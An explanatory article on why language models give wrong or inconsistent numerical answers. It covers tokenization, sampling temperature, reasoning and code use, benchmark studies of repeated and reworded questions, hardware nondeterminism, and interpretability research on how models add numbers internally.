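# Numerical errors and inconsistent answers in language models

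## How a language model answers a question with numbers in it

A large language model is a computer program that answers a question by continuing text, one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now ask them numerical questions, from adding up invoices to averaging a column in a report. Many of the replies are right, but some are wrong, and some change when the same person asks again.

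In 2026 language models helped to settle some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that the company wrote out its results in full in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says Alpöge discovered the proof while working with Claude, Anthropic's model. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified all 17 million lines of the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*,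 2026). Yet in tests at Google, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found that the leading models of 2025 often added two long whole numbers incorrectly when they had no code to run (*AI-rithmetic*).

This contrast is easy to overstate. The proofs date from late 2026 and the sums from models of the year before. Lean also accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it would have rejected a mistake anywhere in those 17 million lines, whereas a sum in a chat window goes straight to the reader. And the models failed only when the sums were long. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, told eight frontier models not to use a calculator and found that they added and averaged numbers of up to 15 significant digits almost perfectly. (The researchers could not rule out that the closed models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5,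 used hidden tools anyway, so they treat the scores as an upper bound.) If a strong model gives a wrong average for a handful of small numbers, the addition is probably not the cause.

### A small table to work with

The following table, from an invented delivery firm, will serve as the example throughout.

| Depot | Month | Delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| North | Jan | 12 |
| South | Jan | 30 |
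| North | Feb | 18 |
| North | Mar | |
| South | Feb | 24 |
| North | Apr | 27 |

What is the average recorded delay at North? The firm recorded three delays there, of 12, 18 and 27 minutes, so the average is (12 + 18 + 27)/3 = 19 minutes. The blank for March means that nobody recorded a figure, so March doesn't count towards the total or the number of months.

### From text to tokens and back

A model receives this table as a single string of tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes, rather than as a grid. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Depending on the model, numbers are split into single digits or groups of up to three. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists the Qwen models and early versions of Meta's Llama among those that use single digits. Newer Llama versions and OpenAI's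 open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. According to Bie and colleagues, GPT-5 also splits numbers into groups of three, starting from the left. They infer from token counts that Gemini 2.5 splits them into single digits. GPT-5 therefore receives 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, while Gemini 2.5 receives it as seven separate digits.

The 27 in the delay table is one token for some models and two for others. Either way, the tokenization doesn't itself indicate the number's value. A model represents each token by a list of numbers that it learned in training, and nothing in the design puts the list for 27 between those for 26 and 28. Anything a model learns about the size of numbers comes indirectly, from how they appear in text. Dutulescu and colleagues ask how often the token 153 would have to appear in the training data before a model could "know" how it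 differs from 154.

A model relates tokens to one another through a mechanism called attention. At each position, it gives every token up to that point a weight and draws information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Attention can connect the 18 with "North" and "Feb", which are just nearby tokens in the string, and can connect that row with the word "North" in the question. The weights depend on the text and on what the model learned in training. Unlike a spreadsheet filter, the program has no rule that gives weight to every North row and none to any South row.

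The model then produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The model therefore writes a number from left to right, while a person adding on paper works from right to left. In 12 + 18 + 27 = 57, the units add up to 17, so a 1 is carried to the tens column, which makes the first digit 5 rather than 4. A model that writes one digit at a time has to account for that carry before it has written the units digit.

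The difficulty is different with larger tokens. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modular Arithmetic* that if the whole answer fits in one token, the model must solve the whole sum in a single pass. A model with single-digit tokens needs only the next digit and can leave the rest for later passes. They call these fundamentally different tasks.

How the software picks the token also matters. Usually it samples, which is to say that it draws a token at random in line with the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance enters. If s(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

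p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary. Suppose that only two tokens are in the running, with scores of 3 and 1. At T = 1 the first has a probability of about 88%. At T = 0.5 this rises to 98%, and at T = 2 it falls to 73%. As T approaches 0 the probability of the top token approaches 100%, and by convention "temperature 0" means that the software takes the top token every time. A low temperature makes the choice more predictable. It does nothing to the scores themselves, so if a wrong digit has the highest score, temperature 0 will select that digit every time.

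### Intermediate steps and code

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, which may not be enough for a long calculation. The usual workaround is a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. For example, once the model has written "12 + 18 + 27 = 57", it can attend to the 57 in a later division. A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

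Extended reasoning can make answers more accurate, but it uses many more tokens and can introduce errors on easier tasks. The models that Kreitner and colleagues tested did hard operations such as multiplication, division and standard deviation well only with long reasoning, using between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per calculation. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) ran Google's Gemini 3 at temperature 0 on a set of elementary number tasks, once with minimal and once with extended reasoning, and mentions no code tool. Extended reasoning raised the share of exactly correct answers from 63.4% to 85.0% on numbers longer than the benchmark's normal range, but lowered it from 92.5% to 86.4% on numbers within that range. It also used about 21 times as many tokens. Ni suggests that extra steps can introduce new errors on problems the model already handled well, which seems plausible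 because the model can get any intermediate number wrong.

This is unaided calculation, because the arithmetic happens in the model's own text. With code execution, the model writes a program, a separate computer process runs it, and the model reports the result. For the delay question, the program could be one line that adds 12, 18 and 27 and divides by 3. In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better at long addition with code than without, though it still made some errors. Kreitner and colleagues observe that the model must still identify the right operation and construct it correctly. It must also supply the right numbers, because the program will average whatever it receives.

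### The steps of a numerical answer

To sort errors, it helps to divide the model's work into five steps: reading the numbers, finding the relevant values, choosing the operation, calculating, and writing the result. These steps do not describe the model's internal parts, and they often overlap in a chain of thought.

Reading the delay table means taking "12" as twelve minutes and the empty cell as a missing record. The best-known failure at this step is the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Ni attributes this error to tokens, because the token after the decimal point is 11 in one number and 9 in the other, and 11 looks larger. The example is now somewhat dated, since nearly all of the eight models that Kreitner and colleagues tested scored perfectly when sorting numbers or picking the largest. Very long decimals are still harder, and Ni found that Claude Opus 4.6 stayed accurate at much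 greater lengths than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.

Next, the model has to pick out the relevant values, which are the three recorded delays at North. A model can be good at arithmetic and poor at this. On Ni's elementary tasks, with numbers of normal length, Claude Opus 4.6 gave exactly correct answers 82.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 76.6%. On questions about lists of numbers, GPT-5.4 did much better, with 98.3% to Claude's 33.9%. The way the models laid out their answers may partly explain that gap, but the reversal is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has more or less of a single numerical ability.

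To choose the operation, a model has to interpret "average recorded delay" as a sum divided by a count, and include only the delays that were recorded. Models seem to be comparatively good at this. Dutulescu and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2025) that scored setting up the calculation separately from carrying it out, and models did better at the setup. According to *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the usual collections of word problems mark only the final answer, so it is impossible to tell from a low score whether a model failed at language, planning or computation.

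The calculation is short here: 12 + 18 = 30, 30 + 27 = 57, and 57/3 = 19. The model still has to write 19 as its answer, and it can get this step wrong. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) includes a solution to a word problem about planting flowers in which the working is correct throughout. The last line of working divides 10 by 2 and gets 5, but the line below it reads "Final Answer: 6". This single example, from an unnamed model, doesn't show how common such slips are. It does show that correct working doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the model generates the final number afresh, as it does every other token.

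An answer is normally right only if all five steps are, so small failure rates add up. If each step succeeded 98% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). Real steps are unlikely to be independent, since a table that is hard to read is probably also hard to search. The 90% figure is therefore only a rough guide to how often a model can get the answer wrong even when it rarely fails at any single step.

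### Wrong answers and inconsistent answers

A model's answers can be wrong or inconsistent, and the two problems are easy to confuse. An answer is wrong if it differs from the true value, which is 19 for the delay question. Answers are inconsistent if they differ from one another when someone repeats the question or puts it in an equivalent form, such as with the table's rows in another order. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey, draws a similar distinction between poor performance and performance that looks adequate but turns out to be unstable.

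Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and agreement is how often repeated or equivalent questions get the same answer, right or wrong. If a model gives the answer i with probability p(i) each time somebody asks, its accuracy is the probability of the right answer, and the chance that two separate runs agree is the sum of p(i)² over all possible answers. A model that gives the right answer, 19, in 70% of runs and one particular wrong number in the other 30% has an accuracy of 70% and an agreement of 0.49 + 0.09 = 58%. A model that gives the same wrong number every time has an accuracy of zero and an agreement of 100%.

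High accuracy implies high agreement between repeated answers. If a model is right 95% of the time, two of its answers to the same question will match at least 0.95², or about 90%, of the time. But high agreement does not imply high accuracy, so temperature 0 can mislead. It may well make a model repeat the same figure, and a user who sees that figure five times is likely to trust it. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* cites evidence that a small change in the numbers of a problem can turn a right answer into a wrong one even when the software makes no random choices. A user can often expose an inconsistent answer by asking again, but needs the true value or a second calculation by a different method to catch a consistent error.

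## The same question, different answers

Researchers measure inconsistency by asking a model the same question repeatedly and comparing the answers. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, and its errors on separate runs are independent, the chance of getting it right on all five of five runs is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so at least one answer will be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

Another model with the same accuracy could answer 80 questions out of 100 correctly every time and the other 20 wrongly every time. It would get five out of five on 80% of the questions. If it also repeated the same wrong number each time, its agreement would be 100%. The model with independent errors has an agreement of only 64% to 68%, depending on how often its wrong answers match.

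A model can also be consistent by luck. One that is right only 55% of the time on a question still has about a 5% chance of answering it correctly five times in a row.

Two scores are in common use for repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are. If a model answers a question n times and gets it right c times, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k),

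where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With five right answers in six runs, pass@4 is 100% but pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Neither score takes any account of whether two wrong answers match, so they measure how reliably a model is right, which is not quite the same as agreement.

### Repeating the question

The most recent figures come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 current models on 544 elementary prompts. People working with pen and paper tried a quarter of the prompts, and 91% of their answers were correct. Each model answered every prompt six times, with the provider's usual sampling settings and without code or web search. The table covers five of the models at the highest reasoning effort tested, and shows the results to expect from four of those six runs picked at random.

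| Model | Accuracy on one run | All four right | Some right, some wrong | None right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 24.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra gets all four runs right on 97.5% of prompts. If its errors fell at random across prompts and runs, that figure would be about 91.5% (0.978⁴). It is higher because the errors are concentrated on a few prompts that the model fails almost every time, so asking again would seldom turn a wrong answer into a right one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, gives a mixture of right and wrong answers on nearly a third of the prompts, so repetition would expose many more of its errors. Four wrong answers to the same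 prompt may also differ from one another, but Kelly and colleagues don't report how often they do.

Only 12 of the 544 prompts are plain arithmetic, so the scores don't measure arithmetic ability. More than half the prompts include an image, and misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers also kept only prompts that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than on everyday questions. Some of the errors are still numerical. In 173 of 303 miscounts, the answer was a near miss, such as being off by one.

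The results also help show how often a model does the working correctly and then writes a different answer, a question the flower-planting problem left open. Kelly and colleagues had another model sort the errors by cause, and it identified 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the response reached the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Nearly all of the 132 cases came from the smallest models.

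### 5.9 = x + 5.11

The answer to this equation is 0.79. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, people began to report that it got such equations wrong. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, one user ran the equation 50 times on each of four versions. Gpt-5-chat-latest, which another user describes as the only one that isn't a reasoning model, was right 4 times out of 50. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was right 47 times, and the smaller GPT-5 mini and nano were right all 50 times. This is one person's informal test, but the gap between 4 and 47 is far too large to be chance, so it would be misleading to attribute gpt-5-chat-latest's failure to every version of GPT-5.

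The counts also show that agreement between runs can be a poor guide to accuracy. The user didn't list the wrong answers, but if all 46 from gpt-5-chat-latest were the same number, two of its runs would agree about 85% of the time (0.08² + 0.92²). Two runs of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning would agree 88% or 89% of the time, depending on whether any of its wrong answers matched. The two versions would then be almost equally consistent, although one is right 8% of the time and the other 94%.

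United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* reports a similar case. Asked to solve 10.9 = x + 10.11 in Microsoft 365, GPT-5 answered −0.21 in "Work" mode. In "Web" mode it wrote and ran a short Python program and gave the correct answer, 0.79. The wrong answer is exactly 1 too low. It is also negative, which could only be right if 10.11 were larger than 10.9, so the mistake resembles the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The author guesses that Work mode passed the question to a weaker model.

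The author then tried the equation in a conversation that switched between models. GPT-5 answered 0.79 and GPT-4o answered −0.21. When GPT-5 was asked again, with GPT-4o's reply now in the conversation, it also answered −0.21. The author calls this contamination, which is a reasonable suspicion because a model draws on everything in the conversation so far. But a single run at each stage can't rule out that GPT-5 would have changed its answer anyway. Settling the question would require running the equation many times with and without the wrong reply in the conversation. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University have studied a related effect of conversation order, as Králl (2026) reported in *A matematikusok rájöttek, mikor kezd el hibázni az AI*, an article on the Hungarian news site Index.hu. However, their work concerns the point at which a chatbot switches from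 useful to harmful replies, not numerical answers.

### Asking on another day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff scored the replies by hand on five criteria, including consistency, which meant giving materially the same answer over time and across different phrasings. Many of the replies were accurate and reliable, and there were only "a handful" of clear failures of consistency.

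In its introduction, the charity singles out a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether, but it doesn't describe this as a numerical error. When its summary of the findings mentions figures, the problem is that chatbots failed to recognise that a figure had changed. That is out-of-date information rather than bad arithmetic, so the test is better evidence about how chatbots look things up than about how they calculate.

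An answer that changes from one day to the next may also have improved. In another trial, Full Fact identified 39 major errors over five months in what chatbots said about false claims circulating online. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. The right answer may also change, as with a question like "What is the current rate?", but the average in the delay table is 19 minutes on any date.

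In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) tested the effect of time alone by using a single dated version of GPT-4o, the same prompt and a temperature of 1 throughout. They sent it one physics task ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, and graded the 6,930 replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The average score was 0.63, with no upward or downward trend over the three months.

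Within each week, however, the score rose and fell depending on the hour and the day. These cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-reply averages, and the gap between the highest and lowest points was 0.14. The two researchers suggest that server load may be the cause, since a provider could use compressed versions of a model when demand is high, but they can't tell from their data whether OpenAI did this. A user would struggle to notice the cycle, because two replies sent a minute apart would often differ by more than 0.14. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26. The result also comes from only one task and a model from 2024.

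### Rewording the question

Rewording here means any change that keeps the right answer the same, such as rephrasing a sentence or reordering the rows of a table. Even the form of the question can matter. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) took 300 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems, and asked each one as an open question, as a multiple-choice question with five options, and as a proposed answer to mark true or false. They ran five models in late 2024, once per question at temperature 0, and people checked the working as well as the final answers.

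GPT-4o was the most consistent, scoring 92% on the open questions and between 89% and 98% on the other forms. GPT-3.5 scored 80% on the open questions but only 17% when the correct choice was always "Something else", the last option on the list. Its working was correct 80% of the time on both forms, so the additional errors came from matching its result to an option.

Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, usually accepted whatever answer was suggested to it. When asked whether a number was the answer, it was right 98% of the time if the number was correct and 10% of the time if it was not, so it replied "true" almost regardless of the number. Its working was correct in only 57% and 46% of cases, respectively. Someone who asks such a model "Is the average delay at North 21 minutes?" learns very little from a yes. The stronger models didn't show this pattern. GPT-4o did slightly better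 on wrong proposals than on correct ones, and the gap was wider for GPT-3.5.

Even line breaks seem to affect how gpt-5-chat-latest answers 5.9 = x + 5.11. The user who ran the four versions of GPT-5 also found that this model was right about 45% of the time when the prompt was on one line and about 10% when the same text took up three lines. Another user in the thread *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve* reported that the model got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right. The extra zero doesn't change the value, but it gives both numbers two decimal places. The thread doesn't give the number of runs behind either observation, so neither is a reliable measurement.

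### Changing the numbers

A model that can work out the average of 12, 18 and 27 should also manage 13, 19 and 28, because the method is the same. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues made a well-known test of this kind, GSM-Symbolic, by turning GSM8K problems into templates and filling in new names and numbers. The models of the time did worse when only the numbers changed, which many readers took as a sign that the models were repeating patterns from their training data rather than reasoning. Those models are long out of date. The test also didn't separate bad logic from slips in arithmetic, either of which can cause a wrong answer to a renumbered problem.

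Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried to separate the two. They made templates from 250 GSM8K problems and filled each one 2,000 times, half with numbers from 1 to 99 and half with numbers from 1 to 9,999. They added constraints where necessary, such as requiring a price to be positive or a number of objects to be whole. The resulting collection, GSM-ALT, contains half a million problems. Six open models, including two trained specially for mathematics, worked through the problems step by step at temperature 0 and without code.

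To classify the errors, the researchers had another model, Qwen2-Math-72B, rewrite each wrong solution with letters in place of the numbers. Suppose a problem asks for the price of 4 pens at $3 each, and a model writes 4 × 3 = 13. With letters this becomes x × y. That formula is correct, so the mistake was in the calculation. If the model had written 4 + 3 = 7, the formula would be x + y, and the mistake would count as a reasoning error. Any solution with faulty logic counts as a reasoning error, even if it also contains a wrong calculation.

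| Numbers in the problem | Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Calculation errors, average of six models | Reasoning errors, average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.2% | 90.8% | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| 1 to 99 | 88.8% | 73.6% | 17.9% | 14.1% |
| 1 to 9,999 | 52.1% | 34.5% | 44.8% | 19.2% |

Three in four errors with the original numbers are errors of reasoning, but with the longest numbers about 72% are errors of calculation. Reasoning errors also become about twice as common, and models sometimes switched to a wrong method when the numbers grew. But most of the large drop in accuracy comes from sums and products that the models set up correctly and then miscalculated.

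The split is approximate. When Yang and colleagues checked 300 wrong solutions by hand, the rewriting had worked for 96% of the calculation errors but only 79% of the reasoning errors. The first drop in accuracy, from the original numbers to numbers from 1 to 99, may also have occurred because the models had already seen the original problems and their answers, which come from GSM8K's training set. Memorization can't explain the second drop, from numbers up to 99 to numbers up to 9,999, because both sets use newly drawn values.

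Newer models are much more consistent on this kind of test. Kelly and colleagues arranged their 544 prompts in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the same logic. They then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each prompt in a family four times. On the 40 families that involve mathematics or following rules, the rate was 98.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 97.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 83.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30.0% for GPT-6 Luna. Reasoning accounts for much of this consistency, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate fell to 55.1% at its low effort setting. Few of these prompts involve long numbers, so the scores don't show that the calculation errors in GSM-ALT have gone away.

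When a model made errors in a family, they were usually on just one of the four prompts. Among the top 12 models, this was true of between 61% and 85% of the families with any error, and in those families the model solved the other three prompts on all six runs. So a right answer to one version of a problem is some evidence that the model has the method, but weaker evidence than one would like that it will get the next version right.

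### Why identical prompts diverge

The simplest cause is sampling, since a long reply gives the software many chances to draw a different token. Suppose that at 20 points in a chain of thought, the most likely token has a probability of 95%. The software will pick the most likely token at all 20 points only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A different token usually leads to the same number through slightly different steps, but occasionally it leads to a different method or to a mistake that the software would otherwise have avoided.

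At temperature 0, the same prompt should always produce the same text, but it often doesn't because of rounding inside the computer. Models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps only a few significant digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In bfloat16, a common format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, and anything in between is rounded to one or the other. Take the sum 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

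Computing a model's scores takes a very large number of such sums. The chips that run the model, called GPUs, divide each sum among many units working in parallel. How they divide it depends on the type and number of chips, and on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), Horace He and collaborators at the company Thinking Machines Lab argued in 2025 that batching is often the main reason users see different outputs. The calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which other requests are in it. The same question sent twice may therefore go through two slightly different sets of additions.

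The differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature 0, this changes which token the model picks, and the two replies diverge from there.

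To find out how much this affects the answers, the researchers ran four small open models at temperature 0 on mathematics and programming problems, using 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The largest effect was on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or just under three of the competition's 30 problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. More individual answers can change than these figures suggest, because accuracy stays the same when a model gets one more problem right and another wrong.

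Reasoning models varied more on most of the tests, probably because their long chains of thought contain more near-ties and more text for an early difference to affect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model of similar size, varied by less than 2 points on AIME 2024. The variation almost disappeared for all four models with 32-bit arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues propose storing a model in 16 bits to save memory but doing every calculation in 32.

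How likely a digit is to change from one server to another depends on the probability the model gives it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several models, GPUs and batch sizes, and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model gives the 9 in "19 minutes" a probability of 99.9%, a change of server is very unlikely to alter it. A digit is more likely to change when the model gives two options about the same probability, as can happen in the middle of a long product.

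A user of a commercial chatbot can do little about this. One user on the OpenAI forum still got different answers after restricting the software to the most likely token, as one would expect if the scores themselves were changing. Providers could prevent it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems whose custom software produces bit-for-bit identical outputs regardless of what else is in the batch, though this has drawbacks.

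## How models represent and add numbers internally

Whether one digit scores well above the others or nearly ties with another depends on the model's internal computation. The simplest case is a short sum such as 15 + 93, where a model can write the answer straight after the equals sign. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, have examined this case closely, mostly in small open models and with numbers that fit in one token.

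A language model is a stack of layers. At each token it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, and every layer adds to the values in that list. A layer consists of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, small units that each respond to some pattern in the activations. When an addition prompt ends with an equals sign, the activations at that sign after the last layer determine the scores for the next token.

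A probe is a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a model's activations. If a probe can read the sum at some layer, the activations there contain that information, but the model may not be using it. To test whether it is, researchers switch off part of the model, or replace that part's activations with those from another addition problem, and see whether the answer changes.

### Size and remainder

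The idea that models add with waves goes back to Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They trained GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model from 2019, on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of new sums right. They then looked at the answer the model would have given if it had stopped at each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was seldom exactly right but often within 10 of the correct sum. The model was approaching the sum gradually, which would be unnecessary if it had simply memorized the answer.

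For 15 + 93, some parts of the model raised the scores of all numbers close to 108. Other parts raised the scores of all numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by 2, 5 or 10. The MLP in layer 33, for example, raised the scores of even numbers. On a plot of scores against possible answers, the remainder-based increases appear as waves that peak at every second, fifth or tenth number. Fourier analysis is the standard way to split a pattern into such waves, so the researchers call them Fourier features.

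The remainder after dividing by 10 already gives the last digit, but 2 and 5 help the model separate neighboring numbers, because a wave with a period of 10 has a broad peak. If that wave has a height of 1 at 108, it is still at 0.81 at 107 and 109, whereas a wave with a period of 2 that peaks at 108 is at −1 there. Equal waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 that all peak at 108 add up to 3 at 108, about 0.12 at 107 and 109, and at most 0.5 at any number that doesn't end in 8. The total is also 3 at 98 and 118, so the model needs the estimate of size to rule those out.

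In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) saw this sharpening directly in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When they switched off just two neurons, one that responds to odd sums and one that responds to even sums, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

Zhou and colleagues tested their account by filtering waves out of the model. Long waves encode a number's rough size, and short waves, with periods of about 10 or less, encode its remainders.

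| Waves removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7% |
| Long waves, from attention | 99.1% |
| Long waves, from MLPs | 35.9% |
| Long waves, from both | 5.9% |
| Short waves, from attention | 78.4% |
| Short waves, from MLPs | 98.1% |
| Short waves, from both | 27.1% |

In this model, the MLPs mainly determine the size of the sum, while attention contributes more to its remainders. The model's errors are consistent with this. Without long waves in the MLPs, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, they were off by less than 6.

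GPT-2-XL seems to have learned these wave-like features from ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on sums alone, they didn't appear, accuracy reached only 94.4%, and the model's wrong answers were often off by one.

However, a model can have these waves without encoding remainders in a form that a probe can read. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than a modern model trained on the same text, but a probe read remainders from the LSTM no better than chance. Still, in models ranging from 124 million to 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), probes read the remainders after division by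 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. These divisors come from writing numbers in base 10. A model trained on sums in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead.

### The helix and the clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a way for a model to add with these features. The method resembles adding angles on a clock face with ten hours instead of twelve, where each hour is 36 degrees. The number 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. Their sum is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15.

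This clock can't distinguish 5 from 15 or 25, because all three have the same position on it. Suppose another part of the model estimates the sum at about 13. The nearest number ending in 5 is 15, so the answer is 15, and any estimate between 10 and 20 would give the same answer. The tens digit comes from the estimate, and the model never has to carry a 1.

One source of that estimate could be a second clock with a period of 100, on which each step is only 3.6 degrees. On this clock, 7 is at 25.2 degrees and 8 is at 28.8, which add up to 54 degrees, or 15. An error of a few degrees could turn 15 into 14 or 16. But the first clock gives the last digit, so the second only has to distinguish 15 from numbers like 5 and 25, and only an error of more than 18 degrees would put the sum closer to one of those.

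In the full account, a model represents a number a by nine values: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With a single period, the points for successive numbers circle a line as they move along it, forming a helix. Each activation is a weighted sum of the nine values, with the same weights for every number.

The two researchers studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. They studied GPT-J, which has 28 layers, most closely. In GPT-J, attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers.

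To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with those that the formula predicts for a different number. This raised the score of the new sum by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 when they used the different number's actual activations and 3.1 when they used a polynomial with the same number of terms. Removing the helix from a layer did about as much damage as removing all of that layer's activations for the number.

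A crucial step is still missing. To add two angles from their sines and cosines, a model has to do something equivalent to

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

For 7 and 8 this is about (−0.31)(0.31) − (−0.95)(−0.95) = −1, the cosine of 180 degrees. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the MLPs use identities like this one, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. The helix for the sum fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well than the other two models, so they think Llama may use additional methods.

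GPT-J also has a direction in its activations along which numbers lie almost perfectly in order (R² = 0.997). But when the researchers added numbers along this line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got over 80%. Small deviations from the line are enough to confuse neighbouring numbers, and the clocks help to distinguish them.

### From layer to layer

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used probes to follow addition through the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. By layer 14, a probe could recognize the form of the expression, such as whether the two numbers were the same. By layer 19, probes could read the carries and the sum almost perfectly, but they could read each digit of the sum reliably only after about layer 28. The correct answer first had the highest score between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

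Feucht and colleagues also found evidence that addition happens near the middle of the network, in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. They could change the answer by altering the two inputs just before the MLP in layer 18, but far less easily by altering them just after it. This suggests that this MLP combines the inputs.

The order in which Yan found the quantities is less informative than it looks. The probe for the sum only had to choose among ten neighbouring totals, such as 500 to 509, so it was mainly reading the last digit. Being able to read the carry from the model also doesn't mean that the model carries a 1 as a person would, because the same information could be a by-product of a good estimate of size. The results support Yan's conclusion that the model calculates the sum rather than recalling it, but they don't show which method it uses.

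### A general method or a bag of heuristics

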